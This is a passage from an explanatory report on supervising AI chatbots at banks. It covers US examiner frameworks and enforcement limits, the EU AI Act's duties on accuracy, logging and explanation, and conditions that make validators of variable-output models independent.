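State supervisors published their own document first. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors announced an AI framework for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank lenders, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The banking journalist Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the framework contains questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so their framework may reach more institutions than the OCC's.

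PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) describes this as moving AI oversight into routine supervision. Examiners may start by asking where the bank uses AI. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) warns that a bank that reports no AI use could still have to show its lists of software, vendors and approved tools, and its records of recent platform changes, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update. The same records would help a validator, whose guarantee lapses when the configuration changes.

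Consequences are the weakest part of this system. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that federal regulators have restricted their own use of supervisory warnings and enforcement actions so that examiners concentrate on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. A bank that hasn't properly tested its chatbot might well have a process problem but no material financial risk. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop the restrictions, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI.

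US banking rules thus have the same gap that Cooper and colleagues found in legal scholarship. The enforceable laws, such as those against misleading customers, are mostly triggered by what a bank did to particular people. Guidance covers failure rates and validation, but nobody can enforce it directly. For now, a bank that wants to hold a supplier accountable for a failure rate has to write the limit and the penalty into the contract.

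### The EU's duties on accuracy and logging

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these ideas into legal duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. A chatbot that decides who may apply for a loan could fall into this category, while one that only explains lending rules might not.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently in that respect throughout their life. For a language model, "consistently" can naturally be read to mean that the failure rate stays within the declared limits, even if outputs vary between runs. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metrics used in the instructions for use, which gives customers and authorities a figure to test the system against. The Act doesn't specify a confidence level or a number of test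 runs, so a declared accuracy of 99% could be based on 100 runs or 100,000.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log can meet these requirements without containing the seed or every detail of the configuration, so they don't guarantee that anyone can reproduce a reply.

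Article 86 of the Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Companies that violate the main duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the US guidance, the Act on paper combines a standard for the distribution, a record of the individual outcome and a penalty.

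The start date for these duties is less settled than the duties themselves. The 2024 text set it at 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A bank that plans to rely on these duties should check the amended text for the date that applies to its system.

### What a validator needs to be independent

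SR 26-2 puts more weight on the rigor and effectiveness of validation than on where the validators sit in the organization. That is reasonable, because an outside firm that only reads the supplier's test report is less independent in practice than an internal team that runs its own tests. But SR 26-2 leaves open how to tell whether a validator was independent enough. For a model with varying outputs, four conditions for independence are fairly easy to check.

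First, the validator needs its own prompts and its own draws, because a supplier that knows the test questions can tune the assistant to them, and a supplier that makes the runs can choose which ones to hand over. If an assistant fails in 1% of runs, a supplier that quietly repeats the 299-run test ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one result with no failures to show the bank. Every transcript in that result would be genuine, so the bank couldn't detect the selection by reading them.

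The pass rule has to be fixed before the first run, including the definition of a failure, the number of runs, the number of failures allowed, and what happens if the result is inconclusive. Otherwise, someone disappointed by the result might be tempted to change the definition, for example by counting a wrong verdict as correct if the assistant also advised the customer to ask a member of staff. The validator can deposit a dated copy of the rule with the bank's auditor.

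The configuration is harder to learn, because the supplier may treat parts of it as secret. The validator can run a failure-rate test without the weights, but it needs the model version, the system prompt, any filters or retrieval software around the model, and notice of changes. Without these, the bank can't know whether the verdict applies to the assistant its customers are using. A supplier who won't disclose these details could at least promise to announce every change, and the validator can test that promise by comparing new replies with stored ones.

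The last condition is that the validator is free to report a failure. SR 26-2 warns of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate a model, and an outside validator who hopes for more work from the supplier has a similar conflict. It helps if the bank pays the validator, the fee doesn't depend on the result, and the report goes to the bank before the supplier can edit it. Even then, the customer and the public have to trust the bank's account of the result unless the bank publishes the rule, the number of runs and the failures.

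A validator who meets all four conditions may still lack the influence that effective challenge requires. If the assistant fails the test and the bank leaves it online because the launch date has passed, nobody has been held to account. The accountable executive should therefore agree in writing, before the test, on what the bank will do if the assistant fails, such as taking it offline or sending eligibility questions to staff until a new version passes.
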